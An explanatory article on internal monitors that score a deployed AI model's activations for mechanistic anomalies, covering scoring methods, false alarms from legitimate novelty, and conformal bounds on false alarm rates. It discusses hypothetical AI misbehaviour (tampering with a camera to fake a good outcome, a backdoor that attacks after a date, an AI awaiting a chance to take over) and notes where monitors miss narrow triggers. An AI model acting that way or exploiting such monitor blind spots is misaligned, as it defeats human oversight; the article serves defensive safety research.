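# In-distribution and out-of-distribution anomalies in the monitoring of deployed AI systems

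## What an internal monitor watches for, and the two forms of the problem

Internal monitoring is a safety measure for deployed AI systems. A developer runs a second procedure, called the internal monitor, alongside the system, called the monitored model. The internal monitor reads the numbers that the model computes between input and output, and raises an alarm if they look unlike anything that came up during testing.

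Deployed systems constantly meet new situations, and most are harmless. For example, a customer asks about a law that took effect last week, or a robot enters a building with an unfamiliar floor plan. The model may have to work in a new way to respond properly, and a monitor that looks for novelty may then raise the same alarm as it would for sabotage. The rate of these false alarms, and whether anyone can put an upper bound on it in advance, depend largely on how closely deployment resembles testing.

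### Why developers would watch the inside of a model

Most checks on AI systems look at outputs, and they work as long as a person can tell a good output from a bad one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) point out that supervision can fail when a model responds to factors its supervisors are unaware of.

An output can also be right for the wrong reason. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the example of an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted by an attacker. The classifier answers "airplane" when it responds to either the features of an airplane or a small checkerboard pattern. If the checkerboard is on a picture of an airplane, the label is correct and the output doesn't reveal the backdoor.

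The standard illustration for more capable systems comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a vault with a camera and a diamond, which stands for a person who is alive and well. An AI system operates the vault's equipment. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted pictures, and the system carries out a plan whose picture looks good. Some plans stop a thief, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce pictures that look just as good. Christiano and colleagues argue that a model which correctly predicts the picture from a tampered camera must in some way represent the tampering, so the missing information is inside the model. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those too.

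In 2022 Paul Christiano, describing joint work with Mark Xu, proposed a way to catch the tampering without knowing beforehand what it looks like. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) starts from situations in which the diamond really did stay in the vault. In these situations the diamond appears on camera for a "normal reason", which is that the camera picks up light from a stable object. For a new situation, one tests whether the normal reason still explains the picture. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the normal reason no longer applies. A mechanistic anomaly is an output like this one, which comes from processes that did not produce such outputs during testing.

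To state the problem generally, let f be the model combined with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let D be the set of inputs on which people accept the model's behaviour, and E[f] the average of f over D. For a new input x\*, the task is to determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the ordinary variation of f on D, and how much comes from new ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis, poses the same problem as whether a network that earns a high reward on average over D earned a high reward on x\* for the same reasons or for a different one.

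This approach doesn't require a full understanding of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that developers could flag an action taken for abnormal reasons even if nobody can adequately describe those reasons. They would still have to know what counts as a single mechanism inside a network, and according to the same paper, current methods identify active features rather than mechanisms. ARC likewise acknowledged in its proposal that it lacked an adequate notion of explanation.

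That gap remains. In 2025, ARC turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs better than random sampling can, though its *Competing with sampling* still mentions anomaly detection as one use for such estimates. In *Returning to ARC*, the announcement of his return as executive director, Christiano wrote that when a model fails, no one can look at its activations and tell that something has gone wrong. As a substitute, the monitors that developers can build today measure how unusual the internal activity is, and people treat the result as evidence about the mechanism.

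### The parts of a monitor

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Reading them takes little extra computation because the model already produces them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study for developers who want to guard language models against misuse, makes this point about the activation probe, a small model that takes the larger model's internal states as input.

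A probe of that kind learns from examples of the harm it should catch, which an anomaly monitor doesn't have. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Xu compared this to running a factory without knowing what a bad widget is, only that the average widget is good. The operators can measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. For an AI system, the measurements are of internal activity, and the good widgets are the trusted set, a collection of inputs on which people consider the model's behaviour acceptable.

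The monitor turns its measurements into an anomaly score, a single number for how far the activity on one input departs from the trusted set. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers choose the threshold using a calibration set, a part of the trusted set that they do not use to fit the monitor.

**Example – Setting a threshold**

A developer with 10,000 trusted inputs fits the monitor on 9,000 of them and scores the other 1,000. The developer then sets the threshold so that ten of those scores exceed it. If deployment brings inputs of the same kind, the monitor should flag roughly one legitimate input in a hundred.

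A false alarm is an alarm on an input that the model handled legitimately, and a missed detection is a harmful case that raises no alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the monitor flags, which is different from the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the monitor in the example has a false alarm rate of 1% and checks 100,000 legitimate inputs and ten harmful ones. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so even if it flags all ten harmful cases, about 99% of its alarms are false.

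A monitor can also rank inputs well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. Researchers often measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes whose thresholds stayed fixed while the underlying model received benign updates. The false alarm rate shifted even though the AUROC changed little. Re-estimating the false alarm rate on trusted benign prompts detected most of the damaging updates, while a check on ranking missed most of them. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how many legitimate users will trigger an alarm.

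### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Conventional anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. Christiano's proposal concerns how the model handles an input, since a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier. In Xu's example of normal behavior on an outlier, a model that has learned to add applies the same algorithm to numbers larger than any it met in training. The vault provides an example of each combination.

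| | The model works in a familiar way | The model works in a new way |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A quiet night. The camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. | A night that looks like many others. The diamond is gone and the camera shows a recording. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Snow covers the skylight for the first time. The camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. | A thief arrives with a tool nobody has seen before. The AI stops the thief with a new defence, or it allows the theft and tampers with the camera. |

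A detector of mechanisms is useful because it should flag the recording and ignore the snow, whereas a detector that examines only inputs will do the opposite. In the lower right cell, however, a detector of mechanisms may flag the new defence as readily as the tampering. ARC acknowledged in the original proposal that a method that detects new reasons may work too well, and flag creative solutions as well as tricks. Some proposals aim to judge the reasons themselves, but they need more than a measure of novelty.

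Whether an anomaly involves a new mechanism depends on how finely one divides mechanisms. Suppose an AI checks every day whether day 50 has arrived, behaves well until then, and attacks afterwards. Testing runs to day 40 and deployment to day 60. Filan doubted that the attack would involve a new mechanism, since the AI follows the same plan throughout. Xu replied that any explanation of the good behaviour in testing would depend on the check always giving the same result, and on day 50 it gives a different one, so the monitor should flag it. He conceded that on the first day of 2024 the same rule would also flag a harmless system that had only ever seen dates up to 2023.

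Filan countered with the example of a person who takes up chess and starts to think about tempo and position for the first time. This can be called the same kind of reasoning as before, but only in terms so general that they would also cover an AI that always waits for its chance to take over and one day finds it. Xu accepted the objection as valid. If the division is too coarse, betrayal counts as normal, and if it is too fine, legitimate work sets off alarms because too much of it counts as new. Nobody has yet defined "mechanism" in a way that settles how fine the division should be.

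### What it means for inputs to come from one distribution

How much harm a fine division does depends on how often legitimate novelty turns up, and estimating that requires knowing where the inputs come from. A distribution is the list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. For a sweet drawn at random from a jar of 60 red and 40 green ones, the distribution is 60% red and 40% green. Someone who takes a sweet, notes its colour, puts it back and shakes the jar before drawing again is making independent draws, because the first colour carries no information about the second.

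If someone draws sweets at random from 60 red and 40 green ones and eats each one, the draws are not independent, because a red sweet at the start leaves fewer reds for later. The order of the colours still doesn't affect their probability. Red then green has probability 60/100 × 40/99, which equals the probability of green then red, 40/100 × 60/99. Data are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data, like these sweets, need not be independent.

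Now suppose a shopkeeper refills the jar halfway through with a different brand. The early and late sweets then differ systematically, so the order matters and exchangeability fails. For a monitor, the early sweets correspond to the calibration set and the late ones to the inputs in deployment.

### Xu's two problems

Xu divided mechanistic anomaly detection into an in-distribution problem and an out-of-distribution problem. In the first, the AI receives an endless stream of inputs from the same distribution and, with a very small probability such as one in a billion, does something terrible. The task is to stop it when that happens.

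An "in-distribution" input can still be very rare. One black sweet in a jar of a billion belongs to the jar's distribution, although a person could draw sweets for a lifetime and never see it. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a circuit that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 either because b is at least as large as both of the others, which happens about a third of the time, or because a equals c, which happens extremely rarely. An input of the rare sort comes from the same source as the rest and produces an ordinary output, but for a reason that may not occur in even a large sample. Probabilities can also be far too small for testing to detect. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take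 roughly 10¹⁸ draws.

For the in-distribution problem, Xu thought it acceptable to flag everything new. Developers list every mechanism that occurs in the trusted set, inspect anything not on the list, and add it if it proves harmless. False alarms should be rare, because a kind of event absent from a very large sample is probably rare in deployment too, and more data should make them rarer still. This argument assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution and that the trusted set contains no bad behaviour. Xu described the second assumption as complicated, since an AI that always aims to make the diamond *appear* safe might behave well on every example in the set.

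The out-of-distribution problem arises when the inputs in deployment come from a different distribution than those in training. During training, the AI protected the diamond by building walls against robbers. Then, in a case that Filan put to Xu, the devil appears and will spare the diamond only if the AI beats him at chess. Xu agreed that winning the game probably involves a different mechanism from building walls, and said that this is the heart of the out-of-distribution problem. More samples from the training distribution help little, because the frequency of chess-playing devils in training can't be used to estimate their frequency in deployment. Real changes are usually more ordinary, such as a change in text length. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* learned from short texts and failed to generalise to the long ones that users submit in production.

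Whether an event is an in-distribution or out-of-distribution anomaly therefore depends on how its frequency in deployment compares with its frequency in testing. The same challenge from the devil is an in-distribution anomaly if it occurs once in a billion nights in both testing and deployment, and an out-of-distribution anomaly if it becomes a nightly event only after deployment. Failures can change category in the same way. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) warns that failures too rare to find by random sampling can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

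Later in the interview, Xu doubted his own terms. He said the main question is whether it is acceptable to flag every new and rare thing. It may be acceptable where the world changes slowly and people have time to inspect each alarm, even if the distribution is not strictly constant. ARC took a similar view of an AI that behaves well in training and turns on its developers in deployment. In that case, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and oversee them more closely. The vault case is more demanding because the AI has to be able to act on a good new plan.

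ARC's original proposal describes false alarms as "quantitatively mild" in a fully in-distribution situation and much more severe after a change in distribution, but it doesn't guarantee either. To choose a threshold, a developer needs to know under what conditions it is possible to guarantee, before deployment, that the monitor will seldom flag legitimate inputs.

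## How a monitor scores activations, and why legitimate novelty scores high

A monitor raises an alarm when an anomaly score exceeds the threshold, so the scoring method determines which legitimate inputs can trigger one. Each of the several methods available to developers detects some kinds of change in the model's activity and misses others, and none of the novelty scores depends on whether the change is harmful.

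### Distance from the trusted activations

The most common score works like the factory inspection in Xu's comparison. The developer runs the trusted inputs through the model and records the activations at one layer, a list of numbers h(x) for each input x. From these lists the developer computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how far each pair of numbers varies together. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

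D²(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

If the numbers are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each number's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. A deviation of 1 therefore adds far more to the total for a number that usually varies by 0.1 than for one that usually varies by 10. The density of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with this mean and covariance falls as the distance grows, so the method amounts to fitting a Gaussian to the trusted activations and flagging points where its density is low.

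Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this score to image classifiers. They fitted a Gaussian to each image class, with separate means and a shared covariance, and measured each input's distance to the nearest class. Language models have no such classes, so Johnston and colleagues computed one mean and one covariance for each layer.

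**Example – One feature dominates the score**

A monitor reads 50 uncorrelated features. On the trusted set the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and the squared distance averages 50 and exceeds 76 for about one input in a hundred. One of the features has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In deployment it takes the value 1, which is ten standard deviations from its mean and adds 10² = 100 to the squared distance. The total rises to about 150, and the monitor raises an alarm. The score is the same whether the feature means "the user is writing in Welsh" or "the camera is showing a recording".

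The layers of a language model contain thousands of numbers. With 4,096 uncorrelated Gaussian features, the squared distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An extra 100 from one feature is therefore ordinary variation, but ten features that each add 100 would raise the total by 1,000 and set off the alarm. This makes the monitor more sensitive to situations that disturb many features at once. An unfamiliar language may well do that, while a narrow trigger for sabotage might disturb only a few.

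The covariance also makes the score sensitive to combinations of features. For example, legal vocabulary and formal tone might each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Together they add about 4 to the squared distance if both are two standard deviations above their means, but 80 if legal vocabulary is two above and formal tone two below, even though neither value is unusual alone. A chatty question about a contract can therefore score higher than a formal one.

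Other scores do not assume a single Gaussian. The local outlier factor, which Johnston and colleagues also tried, compares the density of trusted activations around the new point with the density around its neighbours. A normalizing flow is a network that transforms activations into a simple distribution with a known density, so it can fit shapes a Gaussian cannot. These methods describe the trusted set in more detail but still score a new input by how poorly it fits that description.

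### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed version. The developer trains it only on the trusted activations. Because the compressed version has limited room, the autoencoder keeps the directions in which those activations vary most and discards the rest. The score of a new input is the squared distance between its activations and the rebuilt ones, ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖².

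The feature from the example above shows why this score also rises with novelty. Since the feature hardly varies on the trusted set, the autoencoder may discard it and always return its mean, 0. The feature then contributes an average error of 0.01 on trusted inputs and an error of 1 when its value is 1, the same hundredfold increase as in the Mahalanobis distance. When a familiar feature takes an extreme value, the Mahalanobis distance will be high, but an autoencoder that passes the feature through accurately may reconstruct the value well and give a low score.

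A sparse autoencoder expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Johnston and colleagues used these autoencoders to count the features that were active on a new input but never on the trusted set. This makes it easy to see what has changed, but a feature for Portuguese or tax forms counts as new when the first such text arrives. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, reported that sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

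### Explanations that fail to account for the output

A model's activations can be unusual without affecting its output. To account for this, a developer can use a partial explanation of the output, such as a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them. The developer looks for a circuit that still reproduces the model's output on the trusted set when average values replace everything outside the circuit. For each new input, the monitor runs both the full model and the circuit, and uses the difference between their outputs as the score.

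In the vault, for example, the circuit might carry information about the diamond's position to the predicted picture. If the diamond is gone and the camera shows a recording, the full model still predicts a picture with a diamond, because other components represent the recording. The circuit alone predicts an empty vault, and the gap between the two predictions shows that something outside the circuit produced the picture. Snow on the skylight should leave the gap small if it doesn't affect whether the diamond appears.

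The developer has to decide how much of the model's behaviour the explanation should cover. In his interview with Filan, Xu gave the example of the mechanisms needed to explain 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour on the trusted set. The monitor can then disregard the remaining mechanisms and check whether the explanation still accounts for the output. But a legitimate mechanism that matters only on very rare inputs may fall into the remaining 0.1%, and the monitor will flag it when the model uses it.

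Researchers have tried tracking what contributes to an output with less computation. Johnston and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. They estimated how much replacing each head's activations with their average would change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", then scored these effects instead of the activations. Keenan and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how far the outputs on two inputs depend on the same model parameters. Their monitor treats an output as anomalous if it depends on largely different parameters from the outputs on trusted examples.

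These methods come closer to the definition of a mechanistic anomaly, but they have the same difficulty with legitimate novelty. An AI that has only built walls needs components it didn't use for wall-building to play chess against the devil. If the monitored output includes the choice of plan, a circuit derived from wall-building will fail to account for the chess game, just as it would fail to account for a plan to replace the diamond.

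### How a probe trained on examples of harm differs

A probe learns from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour instead of from trusted inputs alone. In its simplest form, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h(x) + b, and raises an alarm if the sum is large. Training gives large weights to the features that separate good examples from bad ones. If the feature for Welsh has a weight of zero, it contributes nothing to the sum, even at ten standard deviations from its mean.

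This only partly protects legitimate users. The training examples give no evidence about the proper weight for a feature that never varied in them, so a new kind of text can still raise or lower the sum. This may be one reason for failures like that of the Gemini probes on long texts.

A probe may also miss harm that differs from its training examples. Johnston and colleagues trained one to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, and used it to detect when a model was answering with a faulty rule of thumb. It was much less accurate than the probes that inspired it, which detected "sleeper agents", or models trained to misbehave on a cue. With an anomaly score, a developer doesn't have to guess what the harm will look like, but gets more alarms on harmless novelty.

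### A date that never changed in testing

In Filan's example of an AI that attacks on day 50, the rule Xu proposed for catching the attack would also raise a false alarm, because it would flag an ordinary new year.

The Mahalanobis formula leads to the same result. Suppose one feature switches from 0 to 1 on day 50, and another does so at the start of 2024. If all testing took place before both dates, both features have zero variance and Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.0001, each feature adds 1²/0.0001 = 10,000 to the squared distance when it switches. Because the two features had identical values throughout testing, no choice of constant can make the monitor flag one and ignore the other.

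A developer could exclude all dates from the score, but then the monitor would also ignore the check for day 50. A better option is to include simulated future dates in testing. If the model handles them well, the new year becomes part of the trusted set, and if it attacks on the simulated day 50, the developers find out before deployment. This only works for conditions that somebody thinks to vary, and a trigger could depend on almost anything that stayed the same during testing.

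A change of date can also affect much more than one feature. Filan recalled Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023. Its training had contained nothing of the kind, so both the date and the argument about it would have been new for a monitor.

### Common sources of legitimate novelty

Dates are only one example of an ordinary change. The table lists several, with the likely effect of each inferred from how the scores work. Actual effects depend on the model, the layer and the trusted set.

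| Change in deployment | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error | Gap between model and circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New date | High if the date was constant in testing | High if the autoencoder discards the date | High only if the output depends on the date |
| New tool | High if its name and output format activate rarely used features | High for the same reason | High if components outside the circuit process its results |
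| New language | High, and likely to involve many features | High if the autoencoder was trained on other languages | Depends on how much processing the languages share |
| Longer context | High if activations drift with length | Lower if they drift in directions the autoencoder keeps | High if the model must retrieve information in a way the circuit omits |
| Harder task | High if extra steps activate rarely used features | High if the autoencoder discards those features | High if the extra steps need additional components |
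| New combination of familiar features | High if the features are normally correlated | Lower if the autoencoder keeps each feature separately | High if the features interact in a way the circuit omits |

Several of these changes can occur together. Johnston and colleagues fitted their detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A model that answered the hard questions correctly therefore gave an answer that almost never appeared in the trusted set. The researchers had not intended such an extreme shift, and developers could easily miss a similar one in their own data.

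A detector can also raise correct alarms by responding to an irrelevant detail. In the original version of these data, "Alice" appeared in every prompt that called for normal behaviour and "Bob" in every prompt that called for the faulty rule of thumb, so a detector could do well just by responding to the absence of "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore introduced 16 names of each kind and used different names for fitting and testing. In deployment, a detector that relies on such details would flag new customers because of their names.

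Some situations require new reasoning as well as new facts. Filan asked about an AI journalist covering a coup in Russia whose leader calls it off after 24 hours. Xu hoped that the monitor would not raise an alarm if the AI reported the news in its usual way, but would if the AI began to invent the story. Filan then imagined an AI in charge of the Russian military, which would have to solve a problem it had never considered. Xu summed up the objection with the example of an approaching meteor. People would want an AI to take drastic and unfamiliar action to deflect it, but another AI might take drastic and unfamiliar action to start a rebellion during the distraction.

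### Why a better novelty score is not enough

A more accurate description of normal activity would not remove these false alarms, because even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject correct work. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for image classifiers. It distinguishes between inputs from outside the training distribution and inputs that the model gets wrong. In one of its examples, artificially brightened photographs differ from the training images, but the classifier still labels more than 80% of them correctly when the brightening is moderate. A monitor that rejected them all would make the system less useful without preventing many errors.

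Guérin and colleagues tested the argument by simulating a perfect detector, using the known source of each image. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, the classifier had correctly labelled a large proportion of those the detector rejected. The detector also missed the classifier's errors on familiar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases.

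The detector never rejected a correct answer about a new kind of object, but only because a classifier with no label for frogs, for example, cannot identify a frog correctly. A general-purpose language model has no fixed list of answers and can often handle something new correctly, so novelty is weaker evidence that it has made an error.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that a score such as the Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input's features are far from those in training, not whether the input comes from another distribution. A classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no reason to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. Its features for the two animals overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance.

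They also found that irrelevant features obscure the relevant ones. When they kept only the directions that best separated the familiar images from a particular set of unfamiliar ones, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images often worked worse for another, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of novelty to look for. Larger models trained on more data reduced these problems slowly and did not remove them.

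Li and colleagues use a simple example to show that a more accurate model of familiar inputs can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives low density to values far from 0 in either direction, so it also flags very negative values, which are almost always familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model with its mean far below 0 describes the familiar inputs badly, but it ranks larger values as more suspicious and achieves an AUROC of about 0.92.

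The effect also appears in real networks. Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance clearly outperformed ordinary distance, which ignores the covariance. But when Li and colleagues took features from a different network and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike, detection steadily improved, even though the fit to the familiar images got worse.

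Not all of this criticism applies to internal monitors. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and a mechanism detector is not meant to detect changes of distribution. The finding about irrelevant features matters more, because an internal monitor also has to measure distance without information about which features will distinguish sabotage from legitimate work.

#### The score depends on how the activations are expressed

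The density of a point is not a fixed property of the event it represents. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the standard formula for changing variables. If an invertible function g turns an activation h into z = g(h), the density changes as follows:

p(z) = p(h) / |det J(h)|

Here J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of g at h, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which g stretches the space around h. Stretching spreads the points out and lowers their density, while squeezing raises it. So g can change the ranking of points by density even though it loses no information.

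**Example – The same length on two scales**

A feature might record the length of a text in words, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 250 on the trusted set. A text of 10,000 words is then 38 standard deviations from the mean and adds 38² = 1,444 to the squared distance. If the feature records the base-10 logarithm of the length instead, the mean might be 2.65 and the standard deviation 0.2. The same text then has a value of 4 and adds about 46. In the monitor with 4,096 features, only the first version causes an alarm.

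Le Lan and Dinh prove that nearly any ranking of points by density can be produced by a continuous and invertible transformation of the data. Even if the transformed data must follow exactly the same overall distribution as the original, the transformation can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one. A perfect density model is therefore not guaranteed to identify anomalies unless there is a reason to trust the form in which it receives the data.

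A linear change such as rescaling does not affect the Mahalanobis distance if the developer recomputes the mean and covariance, but a non-linear change, like the logarithm in the example, can alter it.

The argument assumes that, given unlimited data, a method should classify an event the same way however the event is represented. According to TransferLab, a group that comments on machine-learning papers, reviewers at a major conference rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this assumption. Their objection is partly reasonable, because developers don't choose representations at random and a trained network tends to emphasise what matters for its task. But the monitor then relies on the representation to capture what matters, and the overlap between cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a trained representation can leave out the difference a monitor needs.

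Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in comparing the input's density under the normal distribution with its density under a background distribution that represents anomalies. Changing how the data are represented multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But this method requires specifying the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

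To avoid the guess, Johnston and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to unlabelled activations from the test data, then compared the two densities. But in deployment, the unlabelled data would include every new language, tool and date along with any sabotage. A high score would then mean that an input is more typical of deployment than of testing, which is also true of much legitimate work. Even without information about harm, a developer can control the number of false alarms by setting the threshold, as long as deployment resembles testing.

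## The bound on false alarms when deployment matches testing

Xu told Filan that he expected few false alarms in the in-distribution problem, even if the monitor flags everything new. If the AI behaved well in a million independent samples, the false alarm rate should be on the order of one in a million, because anything much more common would probably have appeared in the samples. By the same reasoning, the AI can't misbehave much more often than that.

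A short proof gives a precise bound on false alarms for a monitor that raises an alarm when a new anomaly score is higher than every score in the calibration set. The proof doesn't cover a monitor that flags every unseen kind of reason for behaviour. Such a monitor can raise many more false alarms if there are many rare reasons for legitimate behaviour.

### The chance that a new score is the highest

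Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of a new legitimate input, and assume all n + 1 scores are exchangeable. The monitor raises a false alarm if Sₙ₊₁ is strictly higher than all n calibration scores.

At most one of the n + 1 scores can be strictly higher than all the others, and if two tie for first place, none is. The probabilities of being the strict maximum therefore add up to at most 1 across the n + 1 scores. These probabilities are also equal, because exchangeable scores have the same joint probability in any order. It follows that:

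P(Sₙ₊₁ is the strict maximum) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

With a million calibration scores, the bound is 1 in 1,000,001, which agrees with Xu's estimate. The proof does not depend on what the score measures or how the activations are distributed. For example, when the score is the Mahalanobis distance, the bound holds even if a Gaussian fits the trusted activations poorly.

*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which searches generated text for evidence of the internal state that produced it, sets its detection threshold this way, at the highest of 512 calibration scores. A new example without the signal then has at most a 1/513 chance, or about 0.2%, of exceeding the threshold. The paper notes that this guarantee applies to its own test setting and is "not a universal false-positive rate".

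### Conformal p-values

A threshold at the highest calibration score may be so strict that the monitor misses most harm. A developer who can tolerate more false alarms can choose a target rate α, such as 1%, and compare it with the conformal p-value of each new input:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the formula in this form. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) instead counts the calibration scores that are at least as low, because low scores are suspicious in that paper.

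**Example – Computing a p-value**

Suppose a developer has 999 calibration scores, and four of them are at least as high as the score of a new input. The new input's p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm if the target false alarm rate is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%.

Ranking the n + 1 scores shows why the false alarm rate is at most α. A score's rank is the number of scores at least as high as it, including itself, and the p-value of the new input is its rank divided by n + 1. Let k be α(n + 1) rounded down, so that the monitor raises an alarm when the new input's rank is k or less. At most k scores can have such a rank, because if k + 1 scores did, the lowest of them would have a rank of at least k + 1. Since each score is equally likely to have a rank of k or less, the probability of a false alarm is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

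Vovk (2012) calls the general version of this result "almost obvious" in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. If the scores never tie, the probability is exactly k/(n + 1). It falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1), as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) notes for a monitor that reads the internal states of robot-control models.

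The developer can set the threshold at the k-th largest calibration score and flag anything above it. With 1,000 calibration scores and a target of 1%, k is 10. Nine calibration scores then exceed the threshold, and the false alarm probability is 10/1,001, just under 1%. If the threshold were the eleventh largest score, ten would exceed it, and the probability would be 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) compared conformal thresholds with standard alternatives for language models that act as classifiers. On test data from the same distribution, with a target false alarm rate of 1%, the conformal thresholds stayed within the target, while the alternatives missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average and by 3.0 points in one case. Small errors like these matter at scale. In the paper's example of an email filter, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.5% increases the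 number of legitimate emails sent to analysts from 500 to 750 a day.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is higher than every calibration score. If α is lower than that, no input can trigger an alarm, so the monitor meets its false-alarm target but detects nothing. A target of one in a thousand therefore needs at least 999 calibration inputs. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a method for screening DNA orders for hazardous sequences, faced the same limit. Each test had about 55 known hazards for calibration, so the method could not certify an error rate below about 1.8%. *CRC-Screen* reports that certifying 0.1% would require 999.

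### Why the calibration inputs must be separate

The new score has to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, and it isn't if the developer calibrates on the same inputs used to fit the monitor. The monitor fits those inputs better than others from the same source, so their scores are too low.

**Example – Calibrating on the wrong inputs**

Suppose a developer estimates the mean and covariance of 4,096 Gaussian features from 9,000 trusted inputs. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 4,096 on those inputs but about 7,500 on new inputs from the same distribution, because the estimated covariance partly reflects chance patterns in the trusted inputs. The largest squared distance among the trusted inputs will be below 5,000, so a threshold set there would flag almost every legitimate new input.

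If the developer instead calibrates on 1,000 inputs not used in the fitting, the scores of those inputs also average about 7,500, and the bound holds.

The split also saves computation. The original form of conformal anomaly detection recalculates the scores of the whole trusted set for every new input. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which studies language-model agents, explains that a separate calibration set lets developers compute the calibration scores once, before deployment.

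Developers can also lose the guarantee by using the calibration set to choose between models. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone calibrates two prediction models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data. The guarantee no longer applies, although it would have applied to either model alone. A developer makes the same mistake by calibrating a monitor on each of 30 layers and keeping the layer with the most tightly clustered calibration scores. The developer should use other trusted data to choose the layer.

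### The rate for the calibration set in hand

The bound so far is an average over repeated draws of a new calibration set and a new input. A developer usually has only one calibration set and uses it for a very large number of inputs. Bates and colleagues point out that the average guarantee is not very informative for this developer, because it concerns many researchers with different data sets, some of whom will be unlucky.

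The true false alarm rate of a threshold is the probability that a new legitimate score exceeds it. Suppose the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. For each calibration score, consider the probability that a new legitimate score would be higher. These n probabilities behave like n numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores, because a score has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%, a 10% chance of landing in the top 10%, and so on. The highest calibration score has the smallest of these probabilities, and the k-th largest has the k-th smallest. The true rate with the threshold at the k-th largest score therefore has the distribution of the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which is

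Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

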